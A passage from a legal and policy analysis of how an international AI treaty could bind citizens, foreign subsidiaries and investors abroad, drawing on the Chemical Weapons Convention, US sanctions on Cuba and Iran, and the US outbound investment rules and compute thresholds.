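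The number of members with the extension then rose quickly and later levelled off. The OPCW counted 114 in 2011 and 122 in 2013. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) puts the figure at 132 of 193 members (68 percent) on 31 July 2025, an increase of ten in twelve years. Another nine had carried out the duty in part, and the remaining 52 had not reported any such law 28 years after the convention came into force.

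These figures come from members' own reports. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the organisation generally kept the previous entry for the rest. It says that some governments lack an overview of their own laws on the subject, and that some reported less complete legislation than in earlier years. The reports also cover only which laws exist, not whether police or prosecutors use them.

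States tend to miss the duty to extend their penal law to citizens abroad. According to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), 153 members had fully banned chemical weapons for people and companies at home, but only 131 had fully extended their penal law to citizens abroad. Bahrain, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ecuador and Honduras had every basic measure in place except this one. The extension takes one sentence in a statute, and the OPCW has offered model wording since 1996, so the effort involved is unlikely to be the reason. Drafters in some ministries probably copied the prohibitions and did not notice that a separate duty followed.

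For chemical weapons the gap may do little harm, because a citizen of Ecuador who wanted to make nerve gas abroad would find few countries willing to host him. The gap would do more harm under an AI agreement, because a laboratory in N could lawfully advertise for staff and would have good reason to recruit in member states whose laws did not cover their citizens abroad. The agreement could reduce the problem by requiring each state to pass its law before it joins, or by publishing the gaps state by state, as the OPCW does.

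### Other weapons treaties

Treaty drafters have not settled on one formula. The table compares what the main texts on weapons require members to do about their citizens abroad and about assistance.

| Text | Citizens abroad | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No mention; later conferences urged members to cover them | Members may not help states, groups of states or international organisations |
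| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Members must extend penal law to them | Members may not help anyone |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996, not in force | Members must prohibit them from testing | Members may not cause, encourage or take part in a test |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | No express mention; covers "persons" under a member's jurisdiction or control | Members may not help anyone |
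| Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | No mention | States must ban private persons from assisting or financing |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | As in the Mine Ban Convention | Members may not help anyone, or seek or receive help |

The Biological Weapons Convention obliges members to prohibit and prevent forbidden work "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere", but this clause does not mention nationality. Review conferences later tried to fill the gap, and in 2011 the members called on one another to cover their nationals abroad, including companies, where their constitutions allowed it. This was a political appeal that created no legal duty. Some governments had already acted. Britain extended its 1974 offences to British people and companies overseas in 2001, as the official note on *Section 44 Extraterritorial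 application of biological weapons offences* explains. For the 27 years before that, a British scientist could have worked on such weapons in another country without breaking the 1974 act.

Article III of the nuclear test ban is nearly a copy of Article VII, with the same division between territory, control and nationality. Members must "prohibit" their citizens from testing anywhere, but the article does not expressly require penal law. The difference matters little in practice for nuclear testing, because few private people could set off a nuclear explosion. It would matter a good deal in an AI agreement, because a prohibition without a penalty would not deter anyone with a good job offer from N.

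The conventions on landmines and nuclear weapons use a different formula, which the later treaty took almost word for word from the earlier one. Members must prevent and suppress forbidden activity by "persons or on territory" under their jurisdiction or control, including through penal sanctions. This could include citizens abroad, since the words about territory would have been enough if "persons" meant only people on the territory. But a government could defend the narrower reading, much as it could with MIRI's "within its jurisdiction". The two treaties with an express nationality clause were both negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whereas the landmine and nuclear weapons treaties came from separate negotiations. Drafters evidently copy from the nearest precedent, so the choice of which treaty to base an AI agreement on might decide whether it covers citizens abroad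 before anyone has discussed the question.

Unlike the treaties above, Resolution 1540 binds every member of the United Nations, including states that rejected the weapons treaties. The UN Security Council adopted it in 2004 under the part of the UN Charter that gives it this power. All states must have and enforce laws against the making, acquisition or use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and against attempts, assistance and financing. The Council used the same power in 2014 against people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups.

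A Security Council resolution could offer an AI agreement a way around the rule that a treaty does not bind outsiders. It could oblige N itself to stop its developers, and M would hardly need to pursue its citizen. All five permanent members of the Council would have to vote for it or abstain, however, and if they agreed that far, much of the problem with non-member states would already be gone. The wording would also need care, because Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If a new resolution used the same definition, a developer licensed by N's government could claim to have that authority and so escape the resolution.

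### The conviction of Frans van Anraat

The best-known prosecution of a citizen for helping a foreign chemical weapons programme did not use the convention. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in products such as dyes and inks, but one further reaction turns it into mustard gas. Iraq used the gas against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish population. Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he fled to Baghdad and lived there until the invasion of 2003. He then returned to the Netherlands, where police arrested him in 2004.

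His sales had ended years before the convention existed, so Dutch prosecutors could not charge him under the law that implements it. They instead used the Criminal Law in Wartime Act, a 1950s statute that punishes violations of the laws and customs of war, together with the ordinary rules on complicity. In December 2005 the District Court of The Hague convicted him of aiding and abetting such violations and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The OPCW reports that the court acquitted him of aiding genocide because it could not find that he had genocidal intent. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2007 and raised the sentence to 17 years. The Dutch Supreme Court also upheld the conviction in 2009, but cut the sentence by six months because the case had taken too long.

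Much of this is encouraging for M, because a court gave Van Anraat a long sentence for supplying chemicals to people who made weapons, although he made none himself. The Iraqi government wanted the chemicals, but that did not help him. Iraq protected him for 14 years, but the Netherlands could still prosecute him when he returned voluntarily.

M would struggle to follow the Dutch case, which depended on war crimes. Van Anraat was guilty because Iraq had used the gas on people, which was a crime under international law long before the convention. If Iraq had only stockpiled the gas, prosecutors could not have brought the same charge. A training run in N harms nobody in this way, at least until something goes wrong, and no recognised international crime resembles it. M could charge its researcher only with an offence it had created to carry out the AI agreement. If that law had a gap, M would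 have no older crime to charge instead.

Prosecutions under the laws that implement the convention are harder to find, and the known ones concern conduct at home. In 2003 British prosecutors brought charges under the Chemical Weapons Act after police reported traces of the poison ricin in a London flat, though laboratory tests found none. The best-known American case ended in 2014, when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had smeared irritant chemicals on a rival's car and letterbox. No well-known conviction of a citizen for acts abroad seems to exist under a law that implements part (c). In its submission to the United Nations, the OPCW said it could find no state that had claimed universal jurisdiction under its chemical weapons law. Denmark charged an Iraqi general, Nizar al-Khazraji, under its law on war crimes, but he escaped from house arrest before any trial.

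This record is weak evidence that the rule would deter AI researchers, who have reasons to move abroad, such as well-paid, respectable work. It does not prove that the rule fails, because very few private people want to make nerve gas abroad and there may have been almost nobody to prosecute.

### The researcher and her research

Suppose the AI agreement copies Article VII(1) and Article I(1)(d), and M passes the necessary law. That law covers the researcher because she is a citizen of M, and it applies to her work in N because it covers conduct "anywhere". Her employer trains a model above the cap, which the agreement prohibits members from doing. She prepares the data, which falls under the ban on assistance. She has therefore committed a crime under M's law, although she has broken no law in N.

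The prosecutor would also have to consider what she knew. American law punishes only those who act "knowingly". British law, as the Hong Kong Legislative Council reprints it, puts more of the burden on the accused, whose ignorance is a defence only if he had no suspicion about the object and no reason for any. The difference would matter in a large laboratory, where someone who cleans data may not know how many FLOP the final run will use, or her employer might tell her that it is below the cap. The British approach would at least require her to ask, which is probably what M would want. That would be harsh on a junior employee, so M might apply the rule only to people who manage or design the training run.

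All this assumes that the forbidden act is a training run, whose size can be measured. The MIRI draft also bans research that would let developers do more with less hardware, and the chemical weapons model is much less useful there. The convention does not ban research as such. It defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, known or not yet invented, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) lists research among the permitted purposes, alongside medicine, farming and industry. A chemist may therefore study a nerve agent to find an antidote, but not to fill shells.

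Purpose would not separate the researcher's work from legal work in the same way. Her employer wants to sell a useful product, which is ordinarily a peaceful purpose, and the agreement bans the product because it is too capable. A laboratory could also use the same improved training method on a small model that the agreement allows or a large one that it forbids, so she could truthfully say that she meant it for small models. If the law instead forbade any research that might make AI more capable, it would cover much of computer science and statistics, and courts might refuse to apply it as written. The American woman with the irritant chemicals had broken the plain words of the statute, but the judges did not believe that Congress meant a treaty on chemical warfare to cover such a quarrel.

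Drafters could instead set a quantity threshold, as the convention does for the most dangerous chemicals. Only licensed facilities may produce these chemicals, but states may exempt laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine. An AI treaty could similarly exempt experiments that use less than a certain number of FLOP. That would protect students and most university groups, but it would also exempt a researcher in N who tested her ideas on small models and gave the results to colleagues with more chips.

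The other possibility is a list of forbidden topics, like the convention's schedules of chemicals. A list gives people fair warning, which matters in criminal law because courts will not convict someone of an offence that was undefined when she acted. But lists go out of date. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add new chemicals to the strictest schedule, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020. The OPCW found that five years later 82 of the 193 members had put the change into national law, 12 were still working on it, and 99 had done nothing or not reported. AI methods change within months, so a list that took five years to reach fewer than half of national codes would be useless against research at the frontier.

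M could avoid the delay if its statute referred to the agreement's list as updated from time to time. Some members of the chemical convention already refer to its schedules this way. But in countries where only parliament may create crimes, judges might not accept an offence that an international committee can widen without a vote in parliament. M would also need to give its citizens abroad time to leave a project after its subject was added to the list. Otherwise the researcher could immediately become a criminal for work that was legal in both countries when she took the job.

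## Making parent companies answer for foreign subsidiaries

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on citizens abroad leaves out companies, and even Britain's wider version would not cover the subsidiary in N. M can either treat the subsidiary as one of its own companies or put a duty on the parent company, which is within its jurisdiction at home. The United States has tried both, in its sanctions on Cuba and Iran and in its outbound investment control, a law that bans some investments abroad and requires notice of others. These rules deal with trade and investment, so they are evidence about AI training only by analogy.

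### Why the subsidiary belongs to N

The usual authority on a company's nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain)* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911 to build an electricity system in Catalonia. It worked through subsidiaries, three of them Canadian and the others formed under Spanish law. In 1948 a Spanish court declared the holding company bankrupt. Belgium said that most of the shares belonged to Belgians and sued Spain for their losses.

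The judges rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. They reasoned that Spain's acts had injured the company and not its shareholders, so only the company's own state could complain. That state was Canada, where the company was formed and had its registered office, although Canada had stopped pressing the matter years earlier. By the same test, the subsidiary in N is a company of N, even if the parent in M owns every share.

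The judgment strictly settles only which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf. M could argue that making law for a company is a different question, but few governments would be persuaded. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, concluded in its 1987 restatement of foreign relations law that a state may not ordinarily regulate a foreign company just because its own nationals own or control it. The institute allowed exceptions, such as for a programme that serves a major national interest. M would surely claim that its AI agreement qualified, but N would not have to agree.

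There may be an exception for companies that exist only on paper. In 2006 the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted draft articles on diplomatic protection. Under Article 9, some companies with no substantial business where they were formed take the nationality of the state from which their owners run them. Enabulele and Ewere (2013), in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, argue that Article 9 departs from *Barcelona Traction* without support. Even if they are wrong, Article 9, like the anti-evasion ground, would help M only against a shell company.

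M's law for its own companies would still cover a foreign branch, as the British act does. But a parent that wanted to avoid M's law would turn the branch into a subsidiary, which takes little more than paperwork.

### Binding the subsidiary itself

The American rules on Cuba are the most direct because they bind the subsidiary itself. They apply to any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which section 515.329 of the regulations defines to include a company formed anywhere if Americans own or control it. A Canadian subsidiary of an Ohio manufacturer therefore has the same duties as the manufacturer. If it sells tractors to Cuba, it breaks American law, whether or not anyone in Ohio knew about the sale.

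For some years the US government softened the rule by licensing many of these sales. Congress ended most of this licensing in 1992 with the Cuban Democracy Act, and several American allies responded with laws that forbid local companies to obey the US rule.

Such a law would be simple for M to write, because one definition would extend every ban in its AI law to the subsidiary, including any added later. But the definition rests entirely on ownership, the ground for jurisdiction that other states dispute most. It would also make the subsidiary's local managers offenders under M's law, even if they were citizens of N who had never visited M. M could not collect a fine from the subsidiary unless the subsidiary kept money or property in a member state.

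### Penalising the parent for the subsidiary's act

Until 2012, a foreign subsidiary of an American company could legally trade with Iran as long as no American took part in the business. Congress closed this gap in the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, carried out the change in its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012).

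OFAC's *What is the prohibition on U.S.-owned or -controlled foreign entities* explains that under the new rule, section 560.215, a foreign company that Americans own or control may not knowingly deal with the government of Iran, or with anyone under that government's jurisdiction, if an American would be barred from the same deal. If the company does so, the American parent faces the civil penalty, even if the parent did not know about the deal.

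Making a parent company answer for its foreign subsidiaries departs from the ordinary rule that a parent is not liable for what its subsidiaries do. According to the *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, the Iran programme is the only one under the main American emergency-powers statute that extends most of its bans to all foreign companies under American ownership or control. The Cuba rules, which also cover foreign subsidiaries, rest on an older statute. So even the United States, which uses sanctions more than any other country, usually does not extend them to foreign subsidiaries. An AI agreement that required every member to cover them would go further than most governments have been willing to go.

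The rule can be expensive for a parent. In October 2020 OFAC announced a settlement with Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, over its Turkish subsidiary Iscar Turkey, which made and sold cutting tools. Between 2012 and 2016 Iscar Turkey sent 144 shipments of tools, worth $383,443, to a Turkish distributor, knowing they would go on to Iran. Its managers hid the sales from Berkshire, partly by using private email accounts. Berkshire paid $4,144,651, nearly eleven times the value of the goods, even though OFAC lowered the penalty because Berkshire had reported the matter itself.

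Berkshire owned Iscar Turkey through companies in other countries, but this did not affect Berkshire's liability. That is useful for M, because large technology companies also hold their foreign businesses through long chains of companies. The case also gives other parent companies a strong reason to audit subsidiaries that they might prefer not to examine closely. However, it is a poor guide to what would happen in N, because Turkey had not ordered Iscar Turkey to sell to Iran. The subsidiary could have obeyed American law without defying its own government.

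Under the 2012 act, a parent could also avoid the penalty by selling the subsidiary, or ending its business with it, by early February 2013. This makes sense for sanctions, which are partly meant to keep Americans out of the trade. But an AI agreement is meant to stop the training run, and a sale might give a buyer in N a working data centre and trained staff. M would do better to require the parent to shut down the banned work before selling anything.

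### Requiring the parent to prevent the act

The U.S. outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, place the duty on the parent alone. They restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing, banning some deals and requiring investors to notify the Treasury of others. The U.S. Treasury's *Undertaking a prohibited transaction* forbids American people and companies to make the banned deals themselves and requires them to take "all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" such deals by companies formed abroad that they control.

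The subsidiary has no duty under this rule. If it makes a forbidden investment, officials look at what the parent had done beforehand. The regulation lists five things for them to consider: whether the parent had signed a compliance agreement with the subsidiary, held and used its shareholder rights, provided training and required internal reports, had written controls, and tested or audited those controls. U.S. Treasury (2024) adds in a note to the rule that officials will weigh all relevant facts, including whether the parent's steps were reasonable in the circumstances.

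A parent that did all this and was deceived anyway would have a good defence, which Berkshire lacked. The drawback is that if a subsidiary ignored its parent's extensive written policies, M would also have to prove that the parent should have noticed. That may be easier for AI training than for cutting tools, because a large run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and a parent that controls the budget would struggle to explain how it missed them.

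The rules are stricter for deals that only require notification. The parent must report any such deal by a foreign entity it controls, and its efforts to comply do not excuse a failure to file. Treasury imposed the programme's first penalty in July 2026 for a breach of this duty and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reproduces Treasury's announcement of the fine. Amidi, LLC is the American parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, which invests in start-ups. In April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 for not reporting the investment. Treasury said it found the deal through its regular monitoring,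 but did not explain how it set the fine.

The fine was a little more than twice the investment. The U.S. Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) sets the maximum at twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum of more than $360,000, whichever is larger. Twice the value here was $184,956, so Treasury used the fixed sum as the maximum. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the maximum would be $2 billion, which most boards would take seriously.

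Amidi's case shows that a government can find a small deal by a foreign fund and penalise the parent at home for it. It is weaker evidence about the duty to take reasonable steps, because the fund's investment would have been legal if Amidi had reported it. Treasury had not penalised anyone for breaching that duty by then, so nobody yet knows how much effort Treasury will require. The timing would also worry M, because the penalty came fifteen months after the investment and a developer can finish a training run in much less time. M would want the parent to report a planned run before it started.

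### Directing someone else's company

A parent's duty doesn't cover an N company that has no parent in M but is run by a citizen of M. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* addresses this case with a separate ban. An American may not knowingly direct a foreign company's deal that he knows would be illegal for an American. The ban covers people with the authority to make such decisions or take a substantial part in them, such as directors and senior executives, when they use that authority to order or approve the deal.

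M could apply the same idea to training runs. A citizen of M who ran a laboratory in N could not approve a run above the cap, even if citizens of N owned the whole company. The rule would apply to her because of her nationality, without M claiming jurisdiction over the company.

The American version has an exception that would complicate M's case. An executive who recuses herself is not directing the deal, provided she stays out of the decision, the documents and the negotiations with the target. When she recuses herself from an investment, the fund loses her judgement. But at a laboratory, she could hire the team, choose the methods and buy the chips, then recuse herself only from approving the run. An AI agreement would have to define directing a run to include preparing for it, or cover her work through its assistance ban.

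### How to tell who controls a company

A rule that imposes duties on parent companies must define "parent". Under the outbound rules, a parent is anyone who holds more than 50 percent of a company's votes or of the voting power on its board. The general partner of a partnership and the investment adviser of a fund also count as parents, because they may control a fund while owning a tiny share of it.

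Most groups have several layers, so the rules also have to define how control passes down a chain. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Controlled foreign entity*, if one company is the parent of another, all of the second company's votes further down the chain count as the parent's. If the first company holds 50 percent or less of the second, only a proportional share of those votes counts. The regulation then adds up the first company's holdings through different routes.

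Suppose the parent in M owns 51 percent of company A, which owns 51 percent of company B in N, and every share carries one vote. The parent controls A, so all of A's votes in B count as the parent's, which gives it control of B too. Its economic stake in B is only 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26 percent. If B owned 51 percent of a third company, the parent would also control that company, with an economic stake of about 13 percent.

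The result changes if either holding drops to 49 percent, as the table shows.

| Parent's share of A | A's share of B | Parent's direct share of B | Votes in B that count as the parent's | Parent's economic stake in B | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | None | 51% | 26% | Yes |
| 51% | 49% | None | 49% | 25% | No |
| 49% | 51% | None | 25% | 25% | No |
| 49% | 100% | None | 49% | 49% | No |
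| 51% | 49% | 2% | 51% | 27% | Yes |

A parent can thus have a duty to police a company of which it owns 26 percent but not one of which it owns 49 percent. This is defensible because the rule depends on who can give orders, not who collects the profits. But it also makes the duty easy to avoid. A parent with 51 percent of A could sell 2 percent to a friendly investor and lose its legal duty while keeping most of its influence, since a shareholder with 49 percent usually wins votes when many small investors hold the rest.

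Joint ventures are an obvious way to use this gap. If the parent and a partner in N each own half of a company and share the board equally, neither has more than 50 percent, so the outbound rules treat neither as a parent. The Iran rules are stricter and would make the American partner responsible for the same joint venture. They apply if that partner holds 50 percent or more of the company by votes or value, holds a majority of board seats, or controls the company's actions, policies or personnel decisions in any other way.

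An AI agreement would also have to deal with ownership split among several countries' companies, a problem that a single country's law does not have. If companies from three member states each owned a third of a laboratory in N, no member would have a parent company on its territory. The agreement would need to require that their holdings be counted together and specify which member should act.

Control can also come from contracts. A company in M might own no shares in the laboratory but lease it all its chips, lend it money on terms that require the company's approval for major spending, and hold the only licence to sell the finished model. The outbound test would probably miss this, because a lender or supplier has no votes. The last part of the Iran test could cover it, but that part is vague, and companies need to know whether an ordinary supply contract makes them responsible for a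 customer. M could automatically treat a company with 50 percent or more of the votes as in control, and below that require officials to show that the company really made the decisions.

Export controls apply to goods regardless of who owns the company handling them. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that in January 2026 the US Commerce Department fined Exyte, a German engineering company, $1.5 million. Its Shanghai affiliate had admitted to illegally causing the transfer of about $2.8 million worth of semiconductor items subject to American export rules. M could attach similar conditions to the chips it sells to a joint venture in N, but these would not cover chips that were already there or came from elsewhere.

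### When a court in N overrules the parent

All of these rules assume that a parent can tell its subsidiary what to do, but a French court showed in 1965 that it sometimes cannot. The American company Fruehauf owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France, which made truck trailers. The subsidiary had agreed to supply 60 trailers, worth about 1.8 million francs, to the French manufacturer Berliet, which planned to send them to China. American rules banned trade with China at the time, and the US Treasury told Fruehauf to have the contract cancelled. Fruehauf passed the order on to its subsidiary.

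Berliet was an important customer and threatened to claim more than five million francs in damages. The three French directors, a minority on the board, went to a commercial court, which appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and deliver the trailers. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965. It held that cancelling the contract would ruin the company's finances and put more than 600 people out of work, and that the company's interest came before the wishes of its majority shareholder. The US Treasury did not penalise the parent, which could no longer control its subsidiary.

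The duty to take reasonable steps handles such a case best. If a court in N appointed an administrator to continue a training run, the parent in M could show that it had ordered the subsidiary to stop, used its votes and opposed the appointment in court. The parent would then have complied with M's law, and the administrator would have had no duty under that law. Under the Cuba model, the subsidiary would commit an offence in M by obeying a court in its own country. Under the Iran model, the parent would be liable for a training run it had tried to stop, unless M accepted that the administrator's appointment had ended the parent's control.

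The run would still go ahead, however, just as the trailers were still delivered. Fruehauf-France had its own factory and could finish the order without Detroit. An AI subsidiary may depend on its parent for engineers, software and money, which would give M leverage that the US Treasury lacked, because a court in N has no power to make a company in M keep supplying them. M should therefore count cutting off this support as one of the reasonable steps. This would work badly if the subsidiary already had the chips, code and staff to finish the run.

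M would also have to watch for parents that wanted to lose. A parent could quietly ask N's government to order the work to continue, then tell M that it had no choice. Officials in M could ask whether the parent had sought the order, whether it had appealed, and who had brought the case. In the French case the local directors sued, and a parent that gave seats on its subsidiary's board to people likely to sue might have to explain why it chose them.

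## Banning direct investment in foreign AI developers

A duty on parent companies works only if someone in M controls the laboratory. An investor who buys a tenth of a developer in N can't order it to stop training, so M has to forbid the purchase itself. The closest working example is the US Outbound Investment Security Program, which also imposes the duty on parents of foreign subsidiaries. It is a national law aimed at US rivals, and no treaty obliges the United States to keep it.

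The programme started under emergency powers. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) traces it to an executive order of August 2023, in which President Biden declared that certain countries' progress in military, intelligence and surveillance technology threatened the United States. The Treasury's current rules, known as Part 850, apply to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury wanted to withhold the "intangible benefits" that come with American investors as well as their money. These benefits presumably include advice, contacts and a good name.

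### A share purchase under the current rule

If a venture capital firm in California wants to pay $5 million for new shares in a Hangzhou start-up that trains language models, no official reviews the deal in advance. Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* explains that investors must work out for themselves whether the rules ban a deal, require them to report it or do neither.

The firm is a "U.S. person" because it was formed under American law. The term also covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, the foreign branches of American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. A French investor who approves the deal while visiting San Francisco therefore has to obey the rules. M could copy this definition almost unchanged, since it combines nationality with territory and would cover M's citizens in N and foreigners who manage money in M.

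The start-up must be a "covered foreign person", which usually means a Chinese person or company that does one of the listed kinds of work. A company is Chinese if it was formed in China, if its headquarters or main place of business is there, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of its votes, board power or equity. The U.S. Treasury's rule also covers some holding companies elsewhere. If a Cayman Islands company holds a stake in the start-up, buying shares in the Cayman company also counts when the start-up accounts for more than half of that company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses.

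The rules cover buying shares, debt that converts into shares, joint ventures, and buying land or equipment in China to set up a new AI business, with exceptions for listed shares and some stakes in funds. A loan counts only if it gives the lender something that lenders don't normally get, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board. A bank could therefore lend the start-up $1 billion at a fixed interest rate, and a customer could pay years in advance for access to its models. An AI agreement would have to cover both loans and advance payments, because either could fund the same chips as an investment in shares.

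Whether the firm may go ahead then depends mostly on how much computing the start-up uses. A chart by the law firm Pillsbury sets out the current bans, and National Law Review gives the lower threshold for notification. The last column of the table shows the outcome under the rule Treasury proposed in October 2026.

| What the Chinese company develops | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
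| AI only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for it | Ban | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| Other AI trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notification | Ban |
| Smaller AI systems for cybersecurity or controlling robots | Notification | Ban |
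| Smaller AI systems with none of these uses | No duty | Ban |

"Operations" here include integer arithmetic as well as FLOP, so a developer can't get under the line by using a different number format.

The firm has to find out which row applies, and the start-up may not want to tell it. The rules therefore judge the firm by what it knew or could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". WilmerHale (2024) reprints the factors that officials weigh, including the questions the firm asked, the contractual assurances it sought, and whether it ignored warning signs, such as evasive answers, or deliberately avoided learning the truth. This part of the programme would suit an AI agreement well, because a laboratory in N that M's inspectors can't enter will still answer an investor's questions if it wants the investor's $5 million.

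The timing suits M less well, because the rules judge a purchase by the facts on the day it completes. The firm must tell Treasury if it later learns that the start-up had crossed a threshold by then. But if the start-up only begins designing a larger model a year after taking the money, the purchase probably remains legal. M could require its investors to pay in instalments, and to stop paying if the developer goes over the cap.

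Notification can also come as late as 30 days after completion, when the start-up could already have spent the money on a training run. Treasury can make an investor sell shares that it bought illegally. This hurts the investor, but the start-up keeps the $5 million because the money for the sale comes from whoever buys the shares. M would therefore need notice before a deal closes, even though that would slow ordinary investments.

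### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

Congress made the programme permanent in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The act keeps most of the programme's structure but adds countries and technologies. It has no effect until Treasury writes new rules (Skadden, *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026), which it must do by 13 March 2027.

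Treasury published its draft outbound investment rules on 22 October 2026. According to U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), anyone may comment until 7 December. The draft would create a new Part 851, while Part 850 would still apply to earlier deals. The law firm alert *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) confirms that the new rules would not be retroactive. They would not require an investor who has already reported a stake in a Chinese AI company to sell it.

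The biggest change for AI, shown in the table's last column, is a ban on investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", whatever its purpose or size, which the draft would introduce according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, traces the phrase to an executive order of 29 September, in which President Trump renamed AI. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. It is unrelated to superintelligence as MIRI uses the word. A treaty that borrowed the American term without its definition, or the definition without the term, would mean something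 very different from what its drafters intended.

The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries. It also names Venezuela while Nicolás Maduro's government is in power, but Treasury says Venezuela does not currently meet the definition. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the original three sectors of AI, chips and quantum technology. Treasury used its power under the act to add biotechnology.

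Press accounts disagree about a $50,000 minimum in the draft. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* for the Associated Press, describe it as a minimum for the whole rule, which would then cover only larger investments. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says that the minimum removes only the duty to notify, for deals that total no more than $50,000 over 12 months, and that banned deals stay banned at any size. Radar Digital is the smaller outlet, but its account is more specific. If Radar Digital is right, the minimum would not help investors in AI, because the rule would ban every AI deal it covers.

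The draft also widens the group of companies that count as Chinese. A company would be covered if a Chinese person or government body could direct its management, even by contract. Its principal place of business would also include the place where it does most of its work. Rhodium Group connects this to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. After the move, Treasury had trouble justifying its review of an investment in Manus by the American firm Benchmark Capital. Besides staying out of banned deals, American executives at foreign companies would now have to report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct.

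Under a new procedure in the proposed rule, investors could ask Treasury for a non-binding opinion on a planned deal, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a copy of the official press release. This would help honest investors with doubtful cases, though a firm with a favourable opinion could still face a penalty.

### Why a compute threshold wears out

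Treasury had a good reason to drop the thresholds. Rhodium Group says the department concluded that AI was advancing too fast for any single measure to pick out the advanced models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how quickly this happened. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of the two:

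6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the compute that triggers the current American ban. The reasoning model it built on V3 helped to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares in January 2025, the month the American rules took effect. If an American fund had bought into DeepSeek that month, the compute threshold would have required only a notification, although one of the rules about an AI system's intended use might still have banned the deal.

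The problem gets worse as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs *F* operations today will drop below a threshold of *T* operations after log(*F*/*T*) / log(*g*) years. The table applies this formula to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. The first two rates are illustrations, and MIRI's analysis gives the third as a possible rate.

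| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the model drops below 10²⁵ (the current ban) | Time until it drops below 10²³ (current notification) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 6 years 3 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 20 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed compute threshold would become useless within the life of a typical venture fund, about ten years. This already appears to be happening. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An investment ban that started at Forethought's 10²⁷ would therefore have missed most of a leading laboratory's models that year. The MIRI and Miotti cap of 10²⁴ leaves a much larger margin, but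 it too would become useless unless members could lower it.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models have typically been too high. If estimates for other laboratories are also too high, a rule that expects investors to consult public information would lead careful investors in M to turn down some legal deals. Others would learn to dismiss the estimates and accept a developer's assurance that its model was under the compute threshold, which neither they nor M could easily check.

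### Banning money for any AI developer

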